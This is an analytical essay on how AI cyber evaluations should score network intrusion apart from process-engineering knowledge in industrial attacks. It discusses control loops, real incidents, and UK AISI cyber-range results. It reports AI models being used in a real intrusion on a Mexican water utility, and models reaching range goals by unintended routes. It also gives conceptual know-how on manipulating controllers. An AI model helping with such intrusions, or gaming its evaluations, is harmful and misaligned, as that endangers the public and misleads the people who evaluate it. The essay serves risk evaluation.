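# Evaluating AI models separately on network intrusion and on physical-process engineering for industrial attacks

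## What an industrial cyberattack needs: access and process engineering

An industrial cyberattack is an attempt to disrupt or damage a physical plant through the computers that run it. The attacker has to break into the network and reach the machines that control the equipment, and also has to understand how the plant, such as a refinery or water works, operates well enough to do harm through those machines. People who are good at one of these tasks are often very bad at the other.

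The difference between access and process engineering now matters in practice because of large language models. Researchers run these models as agents, in which the model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. Several groups have tested whether such agents could attack industrial systems. Some tests measure whether an agent can break in, others measure its knowledge of the machinery, and a few combine both into one score. Knowing how a plant works makes these scores easier to interpret.

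### How a plant is controlled

The basic unit is the control loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) breaks it down into sensors, a controller and actuators. A sensor measures a quantity such as temperature. The controller compares the measurement with a target value (the set point) and calculates a correction, which an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out. The sensor then measures how the process responds, and the loop repeats.

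In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats this one job. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that gives language models access to real PLCs, describes a PLC's working cycle as a scan. On each scan the PLC reads its sensor values and stored settings, runs its control program, and sends new commands to the actuators. According to NIST, a loop takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

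Operators monitor the process and change its settings through a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI). Engineers write and load the control programs from separate workstations. A database called a historian stores past measurements.

Plants where an accident could hurt someone usually have a further layer, the safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only purpose is to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in those controls would not disable it. Some newer products let the two systems communicate or combine them in one device.

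All of this equipment is operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. An office can usually tolerate a slow network or a reboot, but a continuous chemical process often can't, and its operators may have to plan an outage weeks ahead. Even so, OT has come to resemble IT more closely, because plants have adopted standard operating systems and network protocols and connected themselves to the corporate network. An intruder with ordinary office-hacking skills can therefore get fairly far into a plant's systems, but those skills don't include predicting what the equipment will do next. NIST observes that even defenders often need both OT experts and experts in the particular physical process, working together, to understand the possible physical effects.

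### What happens when a controller accepts a command

A harmless example is a tank of 1,000 litres of water with a 20-kilowatt electric heater. A PLC keeps the water at a steady warm temperature, and a separate thermostat cuts the power if the water gets too hot.

The PLC uses the commonest kind of feedback, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If e is the gap between the target and the measured temperature, the heater command is

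u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term depends on the present gap, the second on the gap that has built up over time, and the third on how fast the gap is changing. Engineers choose the three constants to suit the tank.

Suppose an intruder sends the PLC a message that sets the heater command to full power. The PLC accepts it, and the intruder can read the value back and see that it changed. The attack has fully succeeded in network terms, but the changed value doesn't show what happens to the water.

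The intruder's heater command would most likely have no noticeable effect, because on its next scan the PLC runs its program, computes its own command and overwrites the false one. If a scan takes a tenth of a second, the false command delivers at most 2 kilojoules of heat. Warming this tank by one degree Celsius takes about 4,200 kilojoules, so the water warms by about 0.0005 degrees, too little for an ordinary sensor to register.

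Even if the false command lasts a full minute, the water ends up at most 0.3 degrees too warm. The feedback detects the excess and cuts the heating until the temperature drifts back. A delivery of slightly warmer water would have the same effect, and the plant has a controller to smooth out that sort of disturbance.

The intruder might do better by changing the target temperature, since the control loop would then heat the water. The water temperature rises until the thermostat cuts the power. The tank cools, an alarm sounds, and someone comes to check. The intruder has interrupted the supply of warm water but damaged nothing.

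Zhou and colleagues explain more generally why a valid write may not change the physical process. The value may have no bearing on the process, the control logic may overwrite it, or the write may be too weak to sustain a physical change. Reading a value back can confirm that the PLC stored it, but only a measurement of the process can show a physical effect. One of their test processes is heated and has PID feedback and a protective trip, so the tank is similar to what researchers use.

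Few industrial processes tolerate disturbances as well as a tank of warm water. Others move faster or run closer to their limits, and in some of them a small change at the wrong moment could be serious. But the intruder has to know which processes those are, and the network traffic doesn't label them.

### The two skills and the border between them

Intrusion skill is the ability to gain access, move through networks, and read from, write to or reprogram controllers. Process-engineering skill is knowing how a physical process behaves, where its safety margins lie and how its equipment fails, and being able to use that knowledge. The intruder in the tank example had plenty of intrusion skill but no process-engineering skill.

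MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, makes a similar distinction in its widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, which sorts attacks on industrial control systems (ICS) into twelve columns by what the attacker is trying to achieve. Initial access, discovery and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to the next) each have their own column, separate from "Impair Process Control" and "Impact". The columns match the two skills only loosely, because they group actions by purpose rather than by what the attacker has to know. The *Modify Parameter* technique, for example, covers changes to the values that a control program uses, such as the number of seconds for which a motor runs. An attacker can change that number with a write command, but needs some knowledge of motors to choose a value that would cause harm.

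Reprogramming a controller is the hardest case to classify because it can involve both intrusion and engineering. Loading a program counts as intrusion, and deciding what the program should do to the process counts as engineering. MITRE's *Program Download* (2020) supports this distinction. It covers only the transfer of a program to a controller, and MITRE has separate entries for the changes that the transfer carries. MITRE also lists program download under lateral movement, alongside stolen credentials and copied tools. A test report that says "the model reprogrammed the PLC" sounds alarming, but it could mean only that the model loaded a program.

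One way to classify an attacker's action as intrusion or engineering is to imagine that the same PLC, on the same network, controls a conveyor belt instead of a heated tank. Anything the attacker could still do in exactly the same way is intrusion, and anything they would have to work out again is engineering. By this test, loading a program and writing code that the PLC runs without errors are intrusion, while choosing what the code should do to the tank is engineering. The test is imperfect because a general understanding of feedback control would also apply to the conveyor belt, yet it is engineering knowledge.

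Network intrusion and process engineering also overlap. A full program download may require the controller to stop first, which MITRE notes can itself upset the process, so an attacker can cause physical trouble without knowing what the plant makes. An intruder who copies a program from a PLC also gains a partial description of the process through intrusion alone.

### Disruption and engineered destruction

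The two skills lead to different kinds of harm. Disruption stops or disturbs a process in a way that operators can reverse, such as an outage or the tripped heater above. Engineered destruction is lasting physical damage that an attacker causes by deliberately using knowledge of the process. When MITRE released its industrial catalogue, one of its engineers similarly distinguished attackers who interrupt a service from those who try to damage equipment.

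The word "engineered" matters because damage can also happen by accident. MITRE's *Damage to Property* (2020) includes a case in which control components broke down and the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace caused massive damage. Lasting damage like this doesn't by itself show that anyone designed it. An evaluator who scores only the final state of the equipment can't tell whether the damage came from skill, luck, or a fragile plant.

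*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) examines how much harder the deliberate kind is, and why. Michael Assante had been chief security officer of the body that sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, and Robert Lee had worked in US Air Force cyber operations. They built on the Cyber Kill Chain, a 2011 model by analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides a network intrusion into successive steps. Defenders liked the model because each step gave them a chance to catch the intruder. Assante and Lee thought it stopped too early for industrial attacks, so they added a second stage.

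Their first stage is the break-in. The attacker studies the target, prepares tools, gets inside, sets up a way to send commands, and moves around collecting information. This stage corresponds to an ordinary breach of an office network, and most such campaigns end there, since spying is often worth more to the intruder than sabotage. In the second stage, the attacker uses the collected information to develop an attack for one specific plant and tests it on similar or identical equipment before delivering it. Development may take long enough to leave a considerable gap between the two stages, and it happens mostly on the attacker's own premises, where the defender can't see it.

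The heated tank illustrates why the extra stage is needed. Assante and Lee wrote that to have a significant effect on equipment, attackers must become intimately aware of the process, the engineering decisions behind it, and the design of the control and safety systems. They rated simply denying service to the control system as easier than keeping the option to attack again, and significantly easier than manipulating the process in a designed way. In their two case studies, the Havex malware collected data from thousands of industrial sites with no documented second stage, while Stuxnet went through both stages and reportedly destroyed centrifuges in Iran.

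Two cases don't prove a general model, and the authors acknowledged that forensic evidence from industrial networks is sparse. The stages also don't match the skills exactly. Delivering and installing the finished attack belongs to the second stage but is intrusion work, and research into how a process might be vulnerable can begin in the first. An attacker may also skip most of the first stage if the plant has left its controllers exposed on the internet. This matters for testing AI models because a model that is weak at breaking in could still reach a controller.

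### Process comprehension

Assante and Lee had treated getting from reconnaissance to a working attack as a single step. Two years later, in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) objected that the kill chain gave few details on how an attacker does this. They coined the term "process comprehension" for the understanding an attacker needs of the system characteristics and components, including physical ones, that are responsible for the safe delivery of the service.

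Green and colleagues used a small testbed with a PLC, an operator screen, a historian and remote monitoring equipment to examine what an intruder could learn from each device. No single device held all the information. A copy of the control program from an engineer's workstation included comments identifying each valve. A copy taken directly from the PLC could, in the worst case, contain only memory addresses with no explanations, making it extremely difficult to analyse without other sources. An attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed needed still more knowledge, since a misbehaving plant is easier to notice than a stolen file. Green and colleagues concluded that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than obvious, immediately detectable disruption. They added that the attacker would have to build up this knowledge again for each facility, even among plants of a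 similar type.

This is a demonstration by experts on their own small testbed. They didn't compare attackers who had process knowledge with attackers who lacked it, so the paper doesn't measure how large the handicap is. It does show that process comprehension requires both general engineering knowledge of the field, which Green and colleagues call the attacker's starting point, and information about the particular site. A language model might have much of the general knowledge from its training data, but it would have to get the site information from documents and devices at the plant, or from someone who has them, and then make sense of it.

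Later research has weakened the claim without overturning it. *PCaaD* (2021), short for "process comprehension at a distance", examines how much an attacker could learn from PLCs alone. Programmers often build control programs from standard vendor-supplied library functions, and recognising those functions reveals something about what the program does. The paper reports that this can be automated across systems. It also describes complete comprehension from PLCs alone as a "holy grail", evidently a goal it had not reached. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) considers attackers with incomplete information and still calls process comprehension the main challenge in designing an efficient attack. Journalists covering recent incidents have reached a similar view. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing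 how* describes sending a write command as the easy part and says most attackers lack the engineering knowledge.

### The instruments, and the trouble with a single score

Researchers measure these skills with tests such as capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) and cyber ranges. A CTF is a set of self-contained security puzzles that players solve by finding hidden answers. A cyber range is an isolated network for practising or testing multi-step attacks, so it also shows whether a model can combine the steps.

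A digital twin is a simulation matched to a particular plant or machine and its data. An evaluator can use one to pose questions about the process without involving a network. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulated process sends sensor values to a real programmable logic controller (PLC), and the PLC sends commands back to the simulation, so the test doesn't put a real plant at risk.

A single score for "industrial hacking" depends on the mix of puzzles in the test. If ninety out of a hundred puzzles concern networks and ten concern the physical process, a model can score 90% without solving any of the process puzzles.

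An end-to-end test, in which the model has to go all the way from the network to the physical effect, avoids that problem and runs into another. The chance of success is then a product:

P(effect) = P(access) × P(effect given access)

The last factor is a conditional success rate, the share of runs that complete a stage among those that reached the stage before it. One model might get access in 30% of runs and always produce the physical effect once inside, while another might always get access but produce the effect only 30% of the time. Both succeed in 30% of runs overall. The first would be far more dangerous if used by someone who already had access, such as an insider, while the second would gain more from a partner who knew the plant. A developer choosing safeguards would want to know which kind of model it had built.

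Real results do split this way. Zhou and colleagues ran 240 attempts by five models on real PLCs, starting from a network connection to the controller, and 75 of them (31.3%) sustained the physical effect the task required. Of the failures, 98 ended before the model had read any valid value from the PLC. Another 62 changed a value that the process used but could not sustain the effect. The success rate alone does not show how the failures divided between these stages.

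## Recent attacks that had one skill without the other

Real attacks also fail at different stages, and investigators have described a few recent ones in enough detail to show where. These cases work as rough natural experiments because some of the attackers evidently knew more about the machinery than others. Unlike in a benchmark, nobody controlled the conditions, and the attackers haven't explained their goals.

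### A wrecked refrigeration system

The clearest case of engineering knowledge comes from an attack on an Israeli food producer. Refrigeration engineers went to the plant in May because its cold rooms and freezers were warming up, expecting a mechanical fault. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, which relays the findings of the security firm Profero, reports that an intruder had reprogrammed the controllers and changed the login on the central one, which locked the engineers out. Profero blamed Cyber Isnaad Front, a hacking persona that it believes the Iranian state directs.

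The plant had two refrigeration systems, both using carbon dioxide. On the older one, the intruder changed only settings, including the safety and alarm limits, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the intruder also wiped the controller's configuration, which records which sensor or motor each wire connects to. The engineers needed days to trace the wiring and rebuild the configuration. The intruder then overrode some of the valves, and the system vented its gas and lost three compressors.

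Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the Russian security company's industrial unit, adds that liquid carbon dioxide got into the compressors and destroyed them. The replacements didn't match the originals, so the engineers had to rework much of the system. The Kaspersky and Cooling Post accounts agree on the physical damage, but Kaspersky describes separate cases, while Cooling Post describes two systems in one plant.

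Much of this attack would have worked just as well on other industrial equipment. The attackers got into the company's network with remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update, and they needed no knowledge of refrigeration to change the login or wipe the configuration. The plant lost days to the wiped configuration alone. Destroying the compressors does require that knowledge, and Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had a considerable understanding of how such systems work and where their safety protections are weak.

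That conclusion is based on the damage, since nobody has interviewed the intruder. Someone who overrode valves and limits more or less at random might also have broken something. The intruder changed the protection limits and alarms as well as the valves, which makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### ZionSiphon

ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, is at the other extreme. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026), the first known sample appeared on 29 June 2025, days after the war between Iran and Israel that month. The security company Darktrace later analyzed it. ZionSiphon spreads on USB sticks, installs itself on Windows computers, and checks that it is in Israel and on a water plant's computer before doing anything else.

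The malware never gets past its location check, because a coding error makes the check fail even inside Israel. It then deletes itself. The sabotage code that would run after the check is also unfinished. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's summary of Darktrace's analysis, the function meant to raise the chlorine level only adds a fixed block of text to a settings file. The code for communicating with controllers partly works for one industrial protocol and is incomplete for two others.

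Darktrace thought ZionSiphon could do significant damage if activated. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) is more sceptical, because in most plants changing a file on a Windows computer may not affect the process at all. DomainTools found that the malware contained convincing vocabulary for desalination and chlorine dosing, and the names of real Israeli plants, but no code that would run on a controller. It suggested that a language model might have helped write parts of the malware, but called the evidence inconclusive. It also raised the possibility that somebody built ZionSiphon partly to frighten people, in which case a working payload would matter less.

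ZionSiphon failed first because of an ordinary programming mistake, and its code for communicating with controllers was also unfinished. Either problem would have stopped an attack on a conveyor belt too, so both are failures of intrusion skill. Help Net Security therefore went too far when it compared the two Israeli cases and concluded that "domain knowledge is the whole distance between those outcomes." ZionSiphon's developers knew that chlorine and pressure matter in a water plant, but it is impossible to tell from code that never ran whether they knew what a real plant would tolerate, or how its alarms and staff would respond.

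The sample may not represent its developers' best work. *ZionSiphon* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that Darktrace's analysts considered it a possible "developmental build", an unfinished version that got out early.

Stuxnet is the standard historical example of an attack that combined both skills. Its developers got malware onto the controllers of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and knew enough about the centrifuges there to destroy them, reportedly over a long period without the operators understanding why. Attackers had process knowledge of that quality even earlier. In 2026, researchers at SentinelLabs described fast16, a sabotage tool from 2005 that introduced small errors into the results of engineering simulations instead of acting on machines directly. Symantec's analysts judged that its developers had expert knowledge of the physics involved.

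### The Monterrey water utility

Investigators have not established a role for AI in either Israeli case, but they have in an attack on the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. The evidence there is unusually good because investigators recovered the intruder's own files. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) contrasts this case with an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. Independent researchers disputed that disclosure because it included no technical traces they could check.

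The utility was one victim of a larger campaign. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder, or possibly a small group, broke into nine Mexican government bodies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The security company Gambit Security found the files in late February and published a technical report in April. Gambit counted 195 million identities and tax records among the stolen data, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* says the intruder began by pretending to take part in a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. It also reports, second-hand, that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, executed about 75% of the remote commands across the whole campaign.

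Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the water utility. Dragos reviewed more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts the models had written. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and revised them when they failed. Its main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all built on techniques that were already public. Another tool, for controlling compromised computers, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. The GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. OpenAI described GPT-4.1's role similarly in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, and said it had banned the accounts.

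The industrial part of the attack began in January 2026, when the intruder, who already had access to the utility's office network, told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between control systems and office computers and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Claude had received no briefing on industrial systems, according to Dragos, but it identified the server as a likely route to the utility's OT and rated it a valuable target. It also found that the login page required only a password.

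Claude then read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and automatically tried to log in with them. None worked. Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had got into the OT environment.

It's unclear how much of this Claude did on its own initiative. Dragos stresses that Claude assessed the gateway independently, and that the intruder had shown no earlier interest in OT and no meaningful knowledge of it. In Kaspersky ICS CERT's summary, the intruder ordered the attack after Claude pointed out the gateway. The accounts are compatible if Claude found the target and a person decided to attack it.

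Claude showed intrusion skill and some knowledge of industrial software in this attack. It didn't need to know anything about pumps to see that the vNode server, an industrial gateway, was important, since the same server could sit in front of a water works or a biscuit factory. Help Net Security concluded that a model able to recognise and explain such a gateway supplies what attacks on plants have lacked. But by its own account, most attacks lacked engineering knowledge, such as knowledge of refrigeration, which recognising a gateway does not demonstrate.

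The Monterrey attempt ended at the login page, so nobody saw what Claude would have done with a working connection to the pumps. The case therefore provides no evidence about Claude's process-engineering skill. Its result also applies only to the models available that winter.

Dragos made a narrower claim, which the files support better. It wrote that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but make those systems more visible to intruders already inside an office network. Claude identified the gateway within hours of the intruder getting in, and Dragos says people doing this by hand usually take considerably longer. This is an expert estimate, since nobody timed a human team on the same network.

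### Outages without a known role for AI

Attackers elsewhere caused more physical disruption, apparently without needing a language model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that within six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and knocked a gas-turbine plant in the UK offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI, but the attackers could still have used it, since a model used for planning may leave no trace for the victim to find.

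An outage is weak evidence that the attacker understood the plant. In March 2026, for instance, ransomware hit a server that operators used to monitor and control the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, but the same kind of ransomware could have hit a hospital or a bank. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) reports that staff ran the plant by hand for about 16 hours and that the water stayed safe.

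Poland had a more serious attack on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather. Intruders cut communications between more than 30 wind and solar farms and the grid operator, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska (2026), the national computer emergency team, judged the intruders' aim purely destructive. The same morning, attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the operators' quick response limited the effect.

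Since at least March 2026, attackers whom federal agencies believe to be linked to Iran have used the manufacturer's ordinary configuration software to connect to internet-exposed controllers in the United States. They copied project files and altered the data on operators' screens. Several of these intrusions disrupted operations and cost the victims money (World Economic Forum, 2026). In the reported cases, the attackers had extensive access but did no lasting damage to equipment.

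### How scarce is process knowledge?

These incidents are the main evidence for the popular claim that many people want to damage industrial plants and plenty of them can get in, but few know what to do next. Help Net Security put this most plainly by calling process knowledge the "scarce ingredient". Kaspersky ICS CERT had already given the claim some support by describing many modern attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites the security vendor Waterfall's count of only 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, which is at least compatible with the claim.

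But damage can be rare for reasons other than a shortage of process knowledge. Criminals usually want money, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester told TechTarget that hurting people is bad for their business. TechTarget adds that fear of retaliation probably restrains governments. Some attacks fail because of a plant's built-in protection, which Sweden's minister for civil defence said had stopped an attack on the control systems of a thermal power plant in 2025. The Monterrey intruder never got far enough for process knowledge to matter.

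Some physical damage requires little engineering. Kaspersky ICS CERT mentions an incident in Køge, Denmark, that ended with a ruptured main pipeline. That is lasting damage, but an intruder might cause it with only a rough idea of how a water system works. The food plant is stronger evidence, though only a single case, because the changes there looked more deliberate.

The published cases are also a poor sample. Victims don't have to publicise most failures, and they may never discover that a breakdown was an attack. CERT Polska needed more than three months to analyse the attack on the heating plant and had to leave it out of its first report. The 163 incidents on Kaspersky ICS CERT's list for the second quarter of 2026 are only those that the victims publicly confirmed. An attacker who knew enough to make sabotage look like wear and tear would be missing from such a list, so the public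 record probably understates the skill of the best attackers.

Profero, Kaspersky, Darktrace and Dragos all sell security services or products, which is a reason to trust their technical findings more than their warnings about future threats. *AI in the Breach*, for example, closes by recommending network monitoring and detection, which is part of Dragos's business. Dragos does deserve some credit for also criticising the hype about AI attacking infrastructure on its own, since that probably didn't help its sales. CERT Polska has less of a commercial stake, and its findings on the Polish attacks don't depend on any vendor's forecast.

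A single incident may also show only half of what a group can do. CYFIRMA's *Permanent Attrition and the Shifting Grey-Zone in the Strait of Hormuz* describes a pattern in Iranian operations in which one team gains access for espionage and then hands it to another team for destruction. Investigators who catch the first team see no sign of engineering knowledge, although the same organisation may have engineers elsewhere.

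Attackers can acquire process knowledge without AI, and Dragos believes they are doing so. According to TechTarget, Dragos's annual report for 2026 found that several groups with different political allegiances were mapping control loops inside plants and learning how to disrupt the processes. They got into engineers' workstations and took configuration files and alarm data. Green and colleagues found that an attacker must piece together this site-specific information from different devices. The project files copied from US controllers are the same kind of information. Dragos inferred that these teams "are being told to prepare to act, not just to maintain options."

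Dragos observed the thefts but is guessing about the orders. The thefts also make a language model's general engineering knowledge more useful to an attacker, because the model could use the plant's own files. Kaspersky expects AI tools to make up for attackers' missing expertise soon, but none of these incidents has yet shown a model doing so.

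## The UK AI Security Institute's Cooling Tower range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a cyber range called Cooling Tower, a simulation in which a model attacks an industrial control system in seven steps. A simulation lets researchers safely and repeatedly test what a model would do once past a login page like the one that stopped Claude in Monterrey.

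AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its ranges as simulated networks with a sequence of machines and vulnerabilities. The sequence begins once the attacker has a foothold in the network, which is roughly the position the Monterrey intruder was in when Claude found the gateway. In Cooling Tower, ordinary IT systems come before the control system. AISI's posts about the results don't list the seven steps, but refer readers to a technical paper for more detail.

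Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained what the institute wanted from its ranges. A CTF puzzle is easy to grade, but it doesn't test whether the player could cause a physical effect. A range can check for effects, and for OT Ghanem suggested emulating part of a PLC to see whether the agent could affect it. He was describing ranges in general, so his talk doesn't show what AISI built into Cooling Tower. Affecting an emulated controller is also easier than affecting a plant. The heated tank's PLC, for example, accepted a false command, but the water barely warmed.

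### The results so far

By March 2026, AISI had tested seven models on its two ranges, Cooling Tower and a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, and none had completed Cooling Tower. In April it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, but it failed Cooling Tower. AISI added that this failure did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking OT, because the model got stuck on the IT sections.

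Within a few weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, again in the IT steps before the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

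Ten attempts are too few to estimate the model's success rate precisely. With 3 successes, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so any true rate in that range is hard to rule out. If the true rate were 7%, the model would succeed 3 or more times in only about one in forty sets of ten attempts. A result of 3 or fewer successes would be about as rare if the true rate were 65%.

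The improvement since April is uncertain for the same reason. AISI gave the earlier checkpoint ten attempts at The Last Ones, but its post doesn't give the number for Cooling Tower. If that was also ten, the comparison is 0 successes against 3. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had three successes between them in twenty runs, all three would fall in the later batch about one time in ten. The newer checkpoint also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one, which makes a real improvement more likely.

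As of late October 2026, AISI had announced no later result for Cooling Tower on its blog, although a developer's own safety documents could contain one. In July, AISI published results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but charted only those for The Last Ones and described results on its other ranges as broadly consistent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test with AISI's American counterpart, also gives a range result only for The Last Ones.

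The 3 in 10 result is probably out of date as a measure of the best models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved a much harder corporate network called Zero Energy in every run they completed. Zero Energy has no planted attack path, and its machines run automated protection software. These models would probably get through Cooling Tower's IT sections more often than Mythos Preview did. Zero Energy has no industrial equipment, so the result doesn't show how they would do in the sections that follow.

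### What the score for a whole chain can hide

A run completes Cooling Tower only if it completes all seven steps. The overall success rate is therefore a product of seven conditional success rates, s₁ to s₇:

P(complete) = s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇

A model that passes each of the seven steps 84% of the time will finish about 30% of its runs, because 0.84⁷ is about 0.30. A model that always passes six of the steps and passes the other 30% of the time will also finish 30% of its runs. Small changes in the pass rate also compound over a long chain. Raising it from 84% to 90% at every step raises the completion rate from 30% to 48%, so a large jump in completions doesn't require a breakthrough on any particular step.

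These steps fall into the two groups described earlier, access and effect, so P(complete) = r × q, where r is the rate of reaching the controller and q is the rate of causing the intended effect after reaching it. The table gives invented numbers for two models with the same overall score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the controller (r) | 75 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Runs that then cause the effect (q) | 30 of 75, or 40% | 30 of 40, or 75% |
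| Overall success | 30% | 30% |
| Overall success if r rises to 100% and q stays the same | 40% | 75% |

Model A is good at getting to the controller and poor at using it, and Model B is the reverse. The last row shows how each model would score if a new version always reached the controller but had not otherwise improved. Model B's score would more than double. Anyone who saw only the overall score might conclude that Model B had learned a great deal about industrial plants, when it had only got better at breaking into networks.

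The April failure is the extreme case. If no run reaches the controller, r is zero, so the overall score is zero whatever q is, and there is no data from which to estimate q. An expert in cooling systems and someone who had never seen one would get the same score if both were stuck at the same server. AISI wrote that the failure did not "necessarily" show weak OT skill. This was, if anything, too cautious, because if every run ended in the IT sections, the test produced no information about OT skill.

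The May result puts some limits on the two rates. Three of the ten runs completed the attack, so at least three reached the controller. If only those three did, the model caused the effect every time it reached the controller. If all ten did, it failed at the control system in seven of them. AISI reported only the total, which is consistent with either case. Even 3 out of 3 would leave a 95% interval for q of about 29% to 100%.

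Splitting the score this way doesn't fully explain why a model failed, either. AISI notes that a record of how far a model got doesn't show whether it stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain planning over a long task. A model might have the skill to manipulate a controller and still fail because it lost track of something it found hours earlier.

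The value of q also depends on how the model reached the controller. A model that gets there quickly has more of its budget left, while one that explores more thoroughly may have found useful documents on the way. The conditional rate from a chain is therefore not quite the rate the model would achieve if an insider gave it access to the controller.

### Did the May runs require process engineering?

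The newer checkpoint completed the control-system steps at least three times, which no model had done before. This is evidence of some skill with OT, probably including finding a controller and communicating with it. It is also evidence of process engineering skill only if the last steps required it.

The range may count a run as complete when the model sends the controller a valid command or changes a value stored in it. The same steps would work if the controller ran a conveyor belt, so the whole chain would test intrusion. Alternatively, the range may simulate the cooling process and require a change in its physical state. The model would then need to affect the process itself, but it might still need little engineering, because it could try changes until one had an effect, with no penalty for wrong guesses.

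The model might also find the answer written down. Ghanem said a coherent range could include, for example, a PDF on one machine that leaks information about the architecture of other parts of the network. This is realistic, because real plants have such files too. But if a document tells the model which value matters, an evaluator would need a different test to learn whether the model could have worked that out itself.

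The May result seems to reflect mostly skill at intrusion. AISI describes both of its ranges as small, undefended enterprise networks. It presents the completions as evidence of cyber autonomy and makes no claim about engineering. Its experts also build a route to the goal into each chain, so a model in Cooling Tower can rely on one existing. A real attacker has to find out whether a plant has a weakness that would lead to physical harm, which is a large part of Assante and Lee's second stage.

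The newer checkpoint also improved on The Last Ones, a corporate network with no plant, where better knowledge of cooling systems wouldn't have helped. A general gain in intrusion skill or persistence would explain the better results on both ranges. The April checkpoint had got stuck on IT, and the simplest explanation for the May result is that the newer one got past the same obstacles. The April checkpoint may have been just as good with the control system, which it never reached.

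Some runs may also have reached the goal by a route AISI didn't intend. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router let a model reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. AISI doesn't mention anything like this in its May post about the Cooling Tower runs. But the possibility is a reason to read the logs of a successful run before crediting the model with every skill the planned route requires.

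AISI may already have the data to answer much of this question. Ghanem described scoring agents at predetermined checkpoints and using automatic graders to find where they got stuck, and AISI publishes the average number of steps completed for The Last Ones. Publishing the same figures for Cooling Tower, with a description of the last few steps, would show how much each skill contributed to the 3-in-10 result.

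### An undefended network and a limited budget

The score also depends on test conditions that would differ at a real plant. AISI gives the model its initial access, so r is the rate of reaching the controller from inside the network. An outsider would have to break in first, so the overall chance would also have to be multiplied by the probability of breaking in. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty.

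These omissions matter for process engineering as well as for intrusion. Plant operators who notice an alarm can take over by hand, as the staff in Minot did. An attacker who wants to cause damage before they react has to know what they can see and how quickly the process responds. A range that doesn't penalize raising alarms leaves out some of the hardest engineering, and a model could complete it with an attack that operators would stop at a real plant.

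The result is also harder to apply to a real plant because retries carry no penalty. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 66% of the time. A patient attacker might use a model this way against an unmonitored network, but at a defended plant the first failed attempt could alert the owners and ruin the next two.

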